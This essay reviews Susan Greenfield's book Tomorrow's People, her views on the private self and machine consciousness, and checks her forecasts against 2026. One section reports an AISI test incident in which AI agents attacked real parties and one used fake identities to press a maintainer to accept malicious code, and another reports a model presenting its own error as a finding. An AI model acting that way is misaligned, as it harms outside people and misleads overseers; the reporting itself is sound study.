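# Susan Greenfield's Tomorrow's People (2003): its forecasts and its case for the private self

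## What the book argues: technology and the private self

*Tomorrow's People: How 21st-Century Technology Is Changing the Way We Think and Feel* is a popular science book by the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield. Allen Lane published it in 2003, and a Penguin paperback followed in 2004. Greenfield imagines ordinary life later in the twenty-first century, once information technology, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) have entered the home, the workplace and the body. Her forecasts lead to a warning that these technologies could wear away what she calls the private ego, a person's sense of being a separate individual with thoughts of their own.

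Greenfield was already well known when the book came out. *Susan Greenfield*, Vines's profile for The Independent, described a Londoner, the daughter of an electrician and a dancer, who had become professor of pharmacology at Oxford, director of the Royal Institution (a London body that runs public science lectures) and, from 2001, a life peer (an appointed member of the House of Lords). Her laboratory studied Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and according to an interview in Discover magazine she had co-founded two biotechnology companies. She had also written two books on consciousness. *Science* (2000), a review in the teachers' weekly Tes, summed up her view in the later one, *The Private Life of the Brain* (2000): the mind is roughly the brain in action, and the self is how that brain thinks of itself. This view gives a reason to worry about technology that changes brains, since it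 may change selves too.

### From an abandoned novel to ten chapters

Greenfield told Vines that the book began as a thriller, which she started on a Christmas beach holiday in the Caribbean. Its heroine was a brilliant and beautiful neuroscientist. She soon gave it up because the story plodded, the characters were clichés and the dialogue was wooden. She kept its future setting and wrote about it as non-fiction, with help from a researcher, Milla Harrison.

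The idea goes back at least to February 1998, when the Millennium Dome was being built and predictions were in fashion. In *Brave New Minds*, Greenfield (1998) complained that forecasters expected everything to change except the human mind. She expected people to spend much of the day in virtual reality, with smell and touch as well as pictures and sound. Drugs would alter perception, and genetic engineering would alter what a person brings to experience. She reasoned that controlling all of this together would remove much of the seeming randomness behind individuality. She called the result the New Mind and wondered whether it would know only "a standardised brand of happiness". In *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley had let some of his drugged citizens crave to be different. Greenfield doubted that a thoroughly standardised brain could form such a wish, because only an already deviant brain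 would want to be different.

In her 1998 article, Greenfield imagined people drifting apart into private virtual worlds. She also speculated that they might chill their brains and live in separate periods, even in different centuries. The article included no network, but by 2003 she had added the opposite danger, that minds would merge.

The first of the book's ten chapters is headed "The Future: What is the problem?". The next six cover lifestyle, robots, work, reproduction, education and science, and the last three cover terrorism, human nature and the future. The physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson (2003), in *Dizzy with future schlock*, found most of the first seven to be a rapid catalogue of marvels. Greenfield waits until the end of the lifestyle chapter, for example, to ask whether people who lived like this would keep any sense of a reality that does not respond to their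 wishes. Anderson thought she had a change of heart partway through the terrorism chapter. After describing the weapons, she turns to the many people who could not afford such a future or would not tolerate it. She also asks how deep human nature goes, and whether a society that has lost its families, communities and literate culture will breed cults. She ends with several increasingly gloomy scenarios and a plea to make preserving and celebrating individuality the "ultimate priority".

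### The case for a fragile self

Put together from the opening chapter, the reviews and Greenfield's own speeches and interviews, the argument runs like this:

1. A person's surroundings shape the brain throughout life.
2. Individuality therefore depends on a suitable environment. Nobody gets it simply by being born human.
3. The new technologies change that environment, and the brain itself, more deeply than earlier technologies did.
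4. People can therefore lose the private ego.

The claim about surroundings is ordinary neuroscience. Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change its connections with experience, and Greenfield has explained it in much the same way for years. In *The Two-Dimensional Mind*, she told the interviewer Vize (2009) that even a clone or an identical twin has a unique brain, because each person's experiences leave their own configuration of connections. In *One thing science can't change*, an extract from a public lecture, she went further and said that nobody is quite the person they were a minute ago. Critics accept the basic point. Discover's *Debating Greenfield*, a commentary on her later work, grants that a brain which did not respond to events would have no memory at all. It adds that although any change in behaviour must involve some change in the brain, the brain can change without behaviour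 changing. Plasticity makes it nearly certain that new technology will alter brains, but separate evidence is needed to show that people will then think and feel differently in ways anyone would mind.

*The way we are going* (2003), The Economist's review, gives the clearest statement of how individuality depends on environment. The reviewer explained that, for Greenfield, individualism does not follow automatically from being human and needs an appropriate environment, which people can no longer take for granted. This argument goes some way beyond laboratory findings. "Individuality" can mean being different from other people, and plasticity does bear on that, since people with more similar experiences might well end up with more similar brains. It can also mean having a sense of oneself as a separate person with a private inner life, which is the private ego proper. It is much less obvious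 that this sense depends on variety of experience, since two people could have nearly identical lives and opinions and each still feel like somebody in particular.

Greenfield's fullest account of a suitable environment came in a speech to the House of Lords in April 2006, and it was mostly about books. In *Stumbling into a Powerful Technology*, Greenfield (2006) argued that an author leads the reader through a chain of connected steps. By comparing one such journey with another, the reader builds a personal framework that gives isolated facts their significance. She argued that a child without this framework who sits in front of a multimedia display can react only to the sights and sounds, with what she called the "yuk" or "wow" factor. This is a theory of education more than of the brain. She acknowledged that she had little data. The National Literacy Trust had told her there was no conclusive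 evidence that reading standards were falling, though children's enjoyment of reading had declined over the previous five to ten years.

Greenfield's argument depends mostly on the claim that the new technologies go deeper than the old ones, which is conjecture. In the opening chapter, reprinted in part as *Tomorrow's People Chapter 1* by ISEPP, an American institute that runs public science lectures, she compares a childhood in a cold, smelly hillside cottage with one in a centrally heated suburb. The two would produce very different values, hopes and fears, yet both children would have the same kind of brain as people on the savannah some 100,000 years ago. This is consistent with plasticity, because each lifetime can wire the same inherited brain differently. Greenfield thinks electronic interfaces differ from earlier technologies because they might modify brains and bodies directly. In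 the 2006 speech she added that information technology, nanotechnology and biotechnology were arriving together and converging at a speed nobody had predicted.

That reasoning applies better to implants than to the rest of what she forecasts. Screens and virtual rooms reach the brain through the eyes and ears, as sermons and novels always have, and people have used drugs such as alcohol and opium since ancient times. The Discover commentary points out that agriculture, the Roman Empire and the Victorian era changed human brains too. Greenfield's argument requires the coming change to be different in kind, or at least far larger, and in 2003 she could support that only with forecasts.

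In Greenfield's account, constant connection is one way the private ego could disappear. In a world where everyone is wired to everyone else, she wrote, a person would have no private thoughts and would become "a mere node in a thinking, conscious system". In a review for the Future Cities Project, also titled *Tomorrow's People*, Clements (2003) picked out her image of a "firewall" around the sense of individuality, which other people threaten to breach. Householders in her future need a "real room" where they can get away from the interactive noise, but they find being away from it exposing and disorientating. Her own neuroscience gives some reason to doubt the strongest version of this forecast. In 1998 she had argued that nobody was likely to download a whole mind, because a memory takes its meaning from a person's other memories, from emotion and from a living body. If so, it is hard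 to see how a network could hold somebody's private thoughts in common either. A weaker version, in which people are so rarely alone that they seldom finish a thought of their own, avoids this problem.

Greenfield argues that stimulation on demand could also threaten the private self. People who can summon any sight, sound or virtual companion could stop doing anything for themselves and end up in what she calls, in a phrase Clements quotes, a "passive, sensory-laden state". Because the same systems would supply everyone, people's minds might also become alike.

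Greenfield was speaking from her own field when she discussed drugs. She told the Lords that Prozac, Ritalin and Provigil act broadly on transmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, rather than on a single trait such as mood, concentration or wakefulness, and that the effects can be widespread and long-lasting. In *A higher consciousness*, an interview with Sutton (2005), she said she asked three things about a drug: whether it kills, whether it harms without killing, and whether the person taking it is "really you reaching your full potential". Pharmacologists can test for death and injury, but no assay settles what counts as the real person, and the argument about the private ego depends on that question. According to The Economist's reviewer, Greenfield was frightened that dreams, standardisation and chemicals would together leave people unable to choose.

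The future forecast in *Tomorrow's People* is largely free of illness, and the publisher's blurb for the 2004 paperback calls it a "hedonistic paradise". Greenfield still defends the private self, because she thinks creativity, originality and human achievement all come from private thought. She told Discover shortly before the book appeared that happy people "do not build civilizations". When Vines asked what she would set against hedonism, she immediately answered "Achievement". She also believed that private lives protect a society against terrorism and fundamentalist cults, which helps to explain why the book places a chapter on terrorism where it turns from gadgets to people. These are value judgements, mixed with some history and politics, so readers who value contentment above achievement could accept all her forecasts and neuroscience without alarm.

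Greenfield has sometimes acknowledged the limits of the evidence. In the House of Lords, she called the idea that screens might explain a rise in hyperactivity "speculative" and asked only that somebody test it. Six years after the book, she told Vize that the evidence on what people gain and lose from screens was still "anecdotal".

### Technophiles, Technophobes and Cynics

Greenfield sorts people into three groups by their attitude to new technology. Technophiles welcome it, Technophobes fear it and Cynics doubt that it will change much. She criticises all three, but in the opening chapter she spends longest on the Cynics.

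Greenfield fairly states the Cynics' case against forecasting, which is a decent one. Past forecasts were mostly wrong. One from the late nineteenth century had everybody travelling by hot-air balloon, and a 1950s drawing of the home of the future was full of gleaming appliances but had no computer. Cynics also argue that nobody can foresee the big discoveries, and that everything else is just gadgets. Greenfield has two replies. The first, borrowed from the physicist Michio Kaku, is that the old forecasts failed because they were not made by scientists, who are now well placed to make them. The second is that Cynics have a bad record too. In 1903 the New York Times advised Samuel Langley to stop wasting his time on flying machines, and in 1936 Charles Lindbergh wished that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard would do something of more real value.

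Neither reply does much to support her case. She also cites the remark attributed to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, that the world might want five computers. She means it to embarrass the Cynics, but Watson ran a computer company, so it gives little reason to trust forecasts by people close to the technology. Sceptics were also wrong about aeroplanes and rockets, which shows that surprising things happen but not which ones will. Her argument about direct changes to the brain is better. If those changes come, the Cynics' assumption that people will adapt to new gadgets as they always have may fail, because the people themselves will have changed.

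Greenfield's examples of Technophiles are the engineer Kevin Warwick, who looked forward to being a cyborg (a person whose body or mind works together with built-in or closely worn machinery), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to replace their bodies and brains bit by bit because each improvement would be attractive. She largely agrees with them about what technology might do to people, although she doubted that conscious machines were near. She disagrees about whether to welcome these changes, because she thinks a person would lose the private ego by merging with a larger system.

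Greenfield's objection to the Technophobes is less developed, and she shares much of their fear. But she also thinks technology could bring a life without disease or hunger, she supported genetically modified food, and in 2006 she told the Lords that she was not asking anyone to become "IT Luddites". ISEPP's *Tomorrow's People*, a study guide to the book, adds in the Technophobes' favour that they and the Technophiles would probably agree, against the Cynics, that people must decide in advance what they want from technology. This seems to be the main division, because Greenfield can argue with people who are too hopeful or too frightened about change, but the Cynics expect no change and so see nothing to decide.

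### What Greenfield would do about it

When Vines asked whether the ideal citizen should then be a Technosceptic, Greenfield said no. She wanted "a techno-savvy populace", people who ask how to make the most of the technology they already have, and she used nearly the same words to Vize in 2009. She hoped to achieve this through education, working from the bottom up, and above all through scientific literacy.

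She also proposed a Science Peace Corps, which would develop technology for the old problems of drought, flood, famine, infection, corruption and contraception in poorer countries. In her most optimistic scenario, as Clements reports it, cottage industries join the network and every village has an electronic library. She meant the Peace Corps to help rich countries as well. She told Vines that "taking on stark reality" might let people hold off the technological excesses that threaten individuality, but she did not explain how. Perhaps scientists who work on famine have less time for virtual pleasures, or perhaps contact with hardship directly benefits the self.

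Regulation hardly appears among the remedies, which Vines attributed to Greenfield being an entrepreneur. She was more willing to ask the state for money and attention. In 2006 she called on the government to lead a large public debate and wanted a national study of how children's thinking and learning were changing. In 2009 she wanted the government to pay neuroscientists, computer experts and educationalists to work together.

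Vines objects that Greenfield describes the threat in vivid detail but is much less clear about how to avoid it. The complaint is fair, and her argument about the private ego strengthens it. If surroundings form the self, and a whole society shares those surroundings, then a well-informed individual has limited room to escape them. A techno-savvy public has to make choices, yet Greenfield expects people to lose the ability to choose. Her remedies could still work if they came early enough. She told Vize that there would be a crisis only if people "sleep walk into it". But she never says how early that is, or who should act if most people know the risks, like the new life and carry on.

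Vines also noticed that Greenfield praises tolerance and difference but does not really want everyone to do as they please. She wants them to work hard, reach goals and improve themselves, much as she had done. A school that adopted her programme would have to decide what to do with a pupil who understands the technology well and, as an individual, chooses passive entertainment.

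## Thinking machines and cyborgs: Greenfield, Kurzweil, Joy and Clark

According to The Economist's reviewer, Greenfield expected machines to do almost any task better and faster than people can. She still thought it unlikely that they would take over because, Anderson reported, she knew as a neuroscientist how much more people would have to understand before they could build an autonomous, self-aware machine. She worried more that people would join themselves to a network so closely that they lost the private ego.

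In her opening chapter, Greenfield describes a spectrum of possible beings, from unmodified humans, through cyborgs of carbon and silicon, to thinking machines of silicon alone. Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy and Andy Clark wrote about the same possibilities between 1999 and 2003, and each disagreed with her on a different point.

### Kurzweil, Joy and Clark

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that computers would match and then exceed human intelligence, and that people would merge with them. His best argument for the merger, in a passage Greenfield quotes, is that it can happen without anyone wanting to become a machine. People want bones that do not crumble and organs that keep working, and then they want implants that help them think. Kurzweil saw no obvious place to stop short of replacing most of the body and brain. This is a good argument about what people will choose,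 but it does not show that they would still be the same people after the last replacement.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks found the same prospect reassuring. In *Now monkeys control robots* (Times Higher Education, 2002), a review of Brooks's book *Robot*, Kevin Warwick reported Brooks's view that people need not fear a takeover because they will have become part machine themselves.

Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was not reassured. Greenfield recounts that he began to worry after he overheard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle discussing whether a computer could be conscious. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired in 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics carry a new kind of risk. According to CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, his main reason was that the products of these technologies might soon be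 able to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. Manifest Tech quotes a passage in which Joy also expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Joy's argument does not require machines to be aware, since a virus can spread without a mind. He also took seriously a future in which people lose their freedom even though machines stay under human control. He found this idea in a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book, by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski imagined a small elite that controls the machines and keeps everyone else healthy, occupied and content, but no freer than domestic animals. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane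 but did not think this refuted the argument. Kaczynski's future is close to the comfortable, passive one that Greenfield describes.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed with Joy that self-replication was a real problem, but objected that technological prophets have tunnel vision. Such prophets leave out the society around a technology, which makes one future look unavoidable and the possible remedies look insignificant. The objection also applies to Kurzweil and to much of *Tomorrow's People*. Regulators and customers often create a stopping place on the kind of slope that Kurzweil says has none.

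Clark, a philosopher who ran the cognitive science programme at Indiana University, thought that people had been merging with their tools all along. A 2003 Publishers Weekly review of his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* summarised his view that practically everyone with a laptop or a mobile phone is already a cyborg, and that the mind is "just less and less in the head". Clark had worked out the philosophy behind this in 1998 with David Chalmers, using the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people do their memories. They argued that if the notebook does what a memory does, it should count as part of his mind.

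On this view, people have never had a self free of technology, so the new devices cannot destroy one. Greenfield cannot easily disagree, because she praises books for helping to build an individual mind. However, the reviewer found Clark too cheerful, with only a brief mention of social alienation and information overload.

### Why Greenfield doubted that computers could have minds

Greenfield (1996) was already questioning machine consciousness in The Independent seven years before the book, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game of chess. She argued that consciousness is subjective, so an observer cannot establish it from behaviour. A machine passes the Turing test if an interviewer who questions it and a person, both hidden, cannot tell them apart. A dog or a one-year-old child would fail although both are conscious, and a machine might pass and feel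 nothing. She borrowed the psychologist Donald MacKay's example of an actor, who can speak and behave exactly like Hamlet without having Hamlet's consciousness.

Greenfield accepted that parts of the brain work like a computer. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates the senses and movements needed for driving or playing the piano, and modellers had imitated it well. But a practised driver brakes at a red light without consciously deciding to, and Greenfield thought it no coincidence that computer models had worked best for such unconscious processes.

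Her main argument is about chemistry. Dopamine, one of the brain's transmitters, does more than switch the next cell on or off. Too little of it in one group of cells causes Parkinson's disease, while schizophrenia involves too much dopamine activity elsewhere, so a drug that treats either condition can produce symptoms like those of the other. Dopamine can also modulate a cell, changing its response to other signals for seconds, minutes or perhaps hours while having no effect on its own. Prozac, morphine, amphetamine and LSD act in different ways and produce different states of mind, so chemistry must help determine what consciousness is like.

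In *The Brain as a Computer*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Greenfield (1997) asked how anyone could reproduce this in silicon. A modeller might give dopamine a "ten-times enhancing action", but could use the same figure for any other transmitter that enhanced signals, so the model would lose what distinguishes dopamine from the others.

A programmer could answer this fairly simply, by giving each transmitter its own variable, with its own list of effects in each region of the brain. This would be enormously laborious, but it is not impossible in principle. Greenfield could reply that a program might reproduce every effect of dopamine and still feel nothing, and nobody can show that she is wrong. But that reply no longer rests on the chemistry, which doesn't show that only chemicals can produce feeling, even though it does show that a brain is much more complicated than a set of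 switches.

Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett expected consciousness to arise once a system was complex enough. Greenfield (1996), in *If computers can't feel, they can't think*, compared this to adding ingredients to a curry in the hope that it will eventually taste of Baked Alaska. The thought had come to her at a conference in Tucson, Arizona, where a speaker demonstrated an artificial network that could recognise faces. The network outdid a small baby at perception and learning, but nobody thought it was conscious, whereas most people think a baby is. She decided that the baby differs in having a few crude feelings of pleasure and pain, which grow in range and depth as its brain does. She concluded that feeling was the core of consciousness and that cleverer machines were not getting any closer to it.

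She also thought that consciousness comes in degrees. In her theory, according to *Baroness Susan Greenfield* (Hong Kong Polytechnic University, 2008), the degree at any moment depends on the size of the coalition of neurons that the brain forms for less than a second at a time.

Greenfield admitted that she had no idea how events in brain cells lead to pain, and she agreed with the computer modellers that consciousness emerges from parts that are not conscious. In 1996 and 1997 she asked the modellers only for a realistic strategy, however hypothetical. By 1999 she was calling the idea of a conscious robot "ridiculous", in a passage quoted by Murphy (2015) in *Susan Greenfield & John Searle on Artificial Consciousness*. She now said that the builder would need a body with a whole range of chemicals and a brain accurate "to the very last connection". Murphy thought this made her seem even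 more committed to biology than Searle. Her evidence supports the earlier position better, because she did not know how a brain produces feeling and so could not rule out that something else might.

### Can a machine be dangerous without being conscious?

Greenfield's answer to Joy does not follow from her theory of consciousness, and the story from Tucson counts against that answer. The speaker there admitted to her that he could not see how consciousness would improve his network. If machines can become more capable without consciousness, they can presumably become more dangerous too.

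An incident in July 2026 bears this out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Each worked as an AI agent, using software tools over many steps with little human direction. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, gives the figure as nine out of 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that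 the deception was a by-product of its attempts to finish the task.

AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October and treated it partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as people intended. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe replaying the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on unsound grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

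Whether this counts as self-awareness depends on the meaning of the word. The model could produce reasoning about its own circumstances, including whether it was in a test, which is self-awareness in a practical sense. Greenfield meant having an inner life. The agent put pressure on a stranger whether or not it had one, and the investigation does not settle that question. The researchers studied the model's actions, reasoning and answers, all of which an actor playing Hamlet could also produce.

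The incident was far from a takeover. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible by the permitted route. The agent was pursuing a goal people had given it, and Greenfield could fairly say that a machine would need something more to have ambitions of its own. But Joy's argument never depended on such ambitions, and it is a better guide than hers to this kind of accident.

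### "Almost any task"

In mathematics, Greenfield's forecast about ability is coming true much sooner than her argument required. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge also posted the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and mathematicians reported that the code compiled.

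Office work has proved harder for AI models. The research group Epoch AI has been giving models its own staff's work and judging the results by the standard it applies to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the previous round, in October, which had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt with no human help. The top models scored 65%, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count as failure because someone has to find and fix the errors. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return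 an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models were better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. Epoch had already dropped one simple charting task from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He left out physical work and dealing with other people, which Greenfield's "almost any task" would include.

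Greenfield later became calmer about work. In the Research Live interview *Inside a neuroscientist's mind*, she said that computers are good at processing information, while people have consciousness and insight. Epoch's results give her some support, since the models failed mostly on judgement. But the Riemann proof is hard to dismiss as mere information processing, unless that phrase covers most of what mathematicians do. There is also no evidence that being able to feel would have helped GPT-6 Astra notice its mistake.

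### Does joining a machine erase the self or extend it?

Greenfield feared that people wired to one another would become mere nodes with no thoughts of their own. Vines pointed out that followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein might reject her premise that the mind is purely private, because they doubt that anyone has ever made sense of that idea. Clark would object that minds have always spread into the world around them.

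The first brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from a brain or send signals into it, looked more like Clark's cyborgs than Greenfield's. In his 2002 review, Warwick singled out the work of Philip Kennedy at Emory University in Atlanta, who had used signals from a human brain to operate a computer mouse. In *The REAL Brain Drain*, Greenfield described a chip that could let a paralysed patient move a robotic limb by thought, and in the same passage she warned that such chips might blur the line between people's bodies and the outside world. For the patient, that blurring is the purpose of the device, because being able to move a limb again gives them more power to act as an individual.

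Later devices come closer to reading private thought. People with paralysis have used implants to type and to speak through a synthetic voice, and in 2025 researchers at Stanford University decoded some words that their volunteers had only imagined saying. They also tested a lock that kept the system from decoding until the user thought of a password, and who controls that lock matters a great deal to anyone who shares Greenfield's worry.

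Clark's theory leaves the worry in place and may make it worse. The man with the notebook writes the entries himself and can keep it closed, but if part of a person's mind is on a network, whoever runs the network can read that part and perhaps change it. Someone who believes the mind extends beyond the skull therefore has more to protect than someone who doesn't.

Greenfield's science gives her less reason to fear a full merger. Anderson cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument that connecting digital technology to the workings of the body and mind will be fundamentally difficult. Greenfield's account of dopamine suggests one reason, since an electrical link would carry signals without the chemistry that she thinks gives them their quality. She also imagined that the network would be conscious. If consciousness needs brain chemistry, as she believed, the network's silicon would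 supply none of that chemistry, and each person attached to it would still be conscious separately. Joining the network could take away their privacy and much of their independence without making them part of a larger mind.

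## The forecasts for home, work, reproduction and education, checked in 2026

Greenfield's warning matters most if the technology she described arrives. The table below covers forecasts that her interviewers and reviewers described clearly. "Arrived" means that an ordinary buyer or patient can get roughly what she had in mind. "Partly arrived" means that people have a recognisable part of it, or something else that does the same job. "Not arrived" means that it is still experimental or imaginary, and some forecasts are too vague to judge. Reviewers tend to pick out the strangest items, so the tally doesn't show how accurate the whole book was. The verdicts on household goods are based on what companies were selling by late 2025, and a product on sale may have very few owners.

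The main difficulty in checking these forecasts is dating them. Vines placed Greenfield's networked world in 2050, while The Economist's reviewer wrote of the end of the century. Allen (2009), in *Shelf life*, took the book to be about how "our grandchildren" will live. In January 2004 Greenfield said on the radio that the real and cyber worlds might "soon" merge, according to a transcript by fellow guest Bartle (2004), a game-design researcher. The reviewers give no date for any single gadget.

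An undated forecast is hard to prove wrong, because one that hasn't come true by 2026 still could. Artificial wombs, for example, would prove Greenfield right whether they arrived in 2040 or 2060. Anderson complained that having the entire century to work with let Greenfield treat even the wildest dreams of science fiction as likely.

Some scientists made a riskier forecast in a 2008 special report in the journal Nature. They said people of any age up to 100 might be able to have children, according to The Independent's *The future of fertility*. America's *The future of fertility* adds that they were looking 30 years ahead and expected in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to cost as little as $100. The forecast runs to 2038, but the $100 price already looks hopeless, since a single cycle in the United States costs well over $10,000.

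| Forecast | Verdict | The position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, furniture and views that change on demand (Anderson; The Economist) | Partly arrived | Lights, heating and screens respond to a voice or a phone. A few firms sell motorised furniture for small flats. Walls stay where they are. |
| Toilets and clothes that monitor health (Vines; The Economist) | Partly arrived | Kohler began selling a $599 toilet camera in the United States in 2025. Watches and rings do most of the clothes' job. |
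| Clothes that clean themselves (Vines) | Not arrived | Shops sell fabrics that resist stains and smells, but people still wash them. |
| Glasses that overlay information on the world (Clements) | Arrived | Meta launched its Ray-Ban Display in the United States in September 2025, at $799, with a small display in one lens. |
| Virtual partners and family (Clements; Anderson) | Partly arrived | Many people talk to AI companions, but far fewer use one as a partner. |
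| Work done online from home (Vines) | Partly arrived | Americans work roughly a quarter of their paid days at home. |
| Parenthood at any age and for any couple (The Economist) | Partly arrived | Donors and surrogates make much of this possible. Laboratory-made eggs are not ready for use. |
| Artificial wombs (Clements) | Not arrived | Researchers have supported fetal lambs for weeks, but nobody has grown a baby from conception to birth. |
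| A "24th chromosome" carrying chosen genes (Anderson) | Not arrived | Artificial chromosomes exist in cultured cells and laboratory animals. |
| Nano-machines that alter appearance (The Economist) | Not arrived | Medicine uses tiny particles, but no machines that can remodel a face. |
| Real and cyber worlds merging (Bartle) | Too vague | Greenfield's own example was people on their mobiles ignoring the street. |

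Some of the domestic forecasts came true in an unexpected form. The Economist's reviewer described clothes that would detect a problem in the body and dispense a drug for it. Many people with diabetes already wear equipment that does this, but on the skin rather than in their clothes. A sensor under the skin tracks their glucose and a pump adjusts the insulin. Clements mentions people exchanging CVs through the conductive sweat of a handshake, and today they can swap contact details by holding two phones together. Greenfield had noticed how absorbed people were in their mobiles, but the reviewers' accounts of her future mostly put the computers in walls, clothes and spectacles, and phones now perform many of the functions those computers were meant to have.

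She also expected homes and offices to have air monitors and filters because of terrorism. Many buildings now have them, mostly because of Covid, pollution and wildfire smoke.

### Virtual partners

The Times printed an extract from the book in September 2003. *The Death of Cyber* (2003), a blog post written the same day, quoted Greenfield's forecast that future lives would revolve less around meeting people face to face. People would have relationships through the computer, "or even with the machine itself". The blogger thought it absurd that people would just talk to their computers, and told her to find some evidence.

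Greenfield was right about talking to computers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of these companions varied widely between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

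The blogger was right, however, to argue that online relationships could be as subtle as any others and that the people in them usually met in the end. Gallup found that digital friendships mostly added to in-person ones, and about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those with AI companions reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

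*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adult internet users use AI companions, but this figure depends heavily on how companionship is defined. It includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was simply amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 20% for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That last share is about 2.4% of all adult internet users, so romantic chat with AI is still far from common.

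The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports a much higher figure, with 19% of American adults saying they have chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. The two results are closer than they look because the institute's figure includes anyone who has ever tried it, while Elon asked about the past six months. Many people may have tried a virtual partner once out of curiosity. Elon also put the question only to people who use language models at least occasionally.

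The companions that people do use are close to the "designer partner" that Greenfield imagined and Clements described. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* describes companions that supply emotional talk, role play or sexual content as the user wishes. Virtual relatives are a much smaller business, and the nearest thing to them is probably the chatbots that some companies sell to imitate a customer's dead parent or spouse.

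According to The Economist's reviewer, Greenfield expected people to find each other too troublesome compared with their screens. But 59% of the companion users in Elon's survey would rather talk to friends and family, while 11% would rather talk to AI. Still, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and only 31% had a lot of trust that their conversations were private. Greenfield feared that constant connection would end private thought, and some of these users are telling chatbots their private thoughts without much confidence that no one else can read them.

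### Work and the two-hour day

The people in Greenfield's future work on the web, and Clements adds that a virtual boss receives their performance statistics. Office workers had most of the necessary equipment well before 2020, but large numbers of them began working from home only during the pandemic. Cooks, nurses and builders could not work from home even then, and many office workers have since gone back to the office for part of the week.

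AI has spread quickly through work, but most employees who use it don't do so daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The two surveys can easily differ because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people. A small firm and a bank with thousands of staff each count as one business, and an employee might occasionally use a chatbot that the firm hasn't adopted.

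The book contains a warning about forecasts of this kind. Anderson says that Greenfield recalled, as amusing history, how George Bernard Shaw and John Maynard Keynes had expected people to be working about two hours a day by now. Keynes's figure was slightly higher, since in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he imagined three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, within a hundred years. Four years before that deadline, employees in the American private sector average about 34 hours a week.

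Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people in the advanced economies would become, but wrong about how they would use the gain. They took far more of it as income than as free time. Better machines may therefore not shorten the working day much, even if they do most of the work people do now. Anderson thought that technology changes the nature of work and the make-up of the workforce. With 16% of employees using AI every day, that change is well under way in some offices but has barely begun in many other workplaces.

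### Reproduction in the clinic and the laboratory

Greenfield's book forecasts that laboratory methods could make almost anyone a parent. It also imagines artificial wombs and people choosing or adding to a child's genes. A New Humanist article on reproductive technology opens with an imaginary crime in 2073, in which a man steals a paper cup that a famous footballer has drunk from, hoping to raise a star striker. An unregulated laboratory turns cells from the saliva into sperm and eggs, joins them, and grows the embryo in an artificial womb, and the thief collects the baby nine months later. Medicine is at a very different stage with each of the technologies in Greenfield's book.

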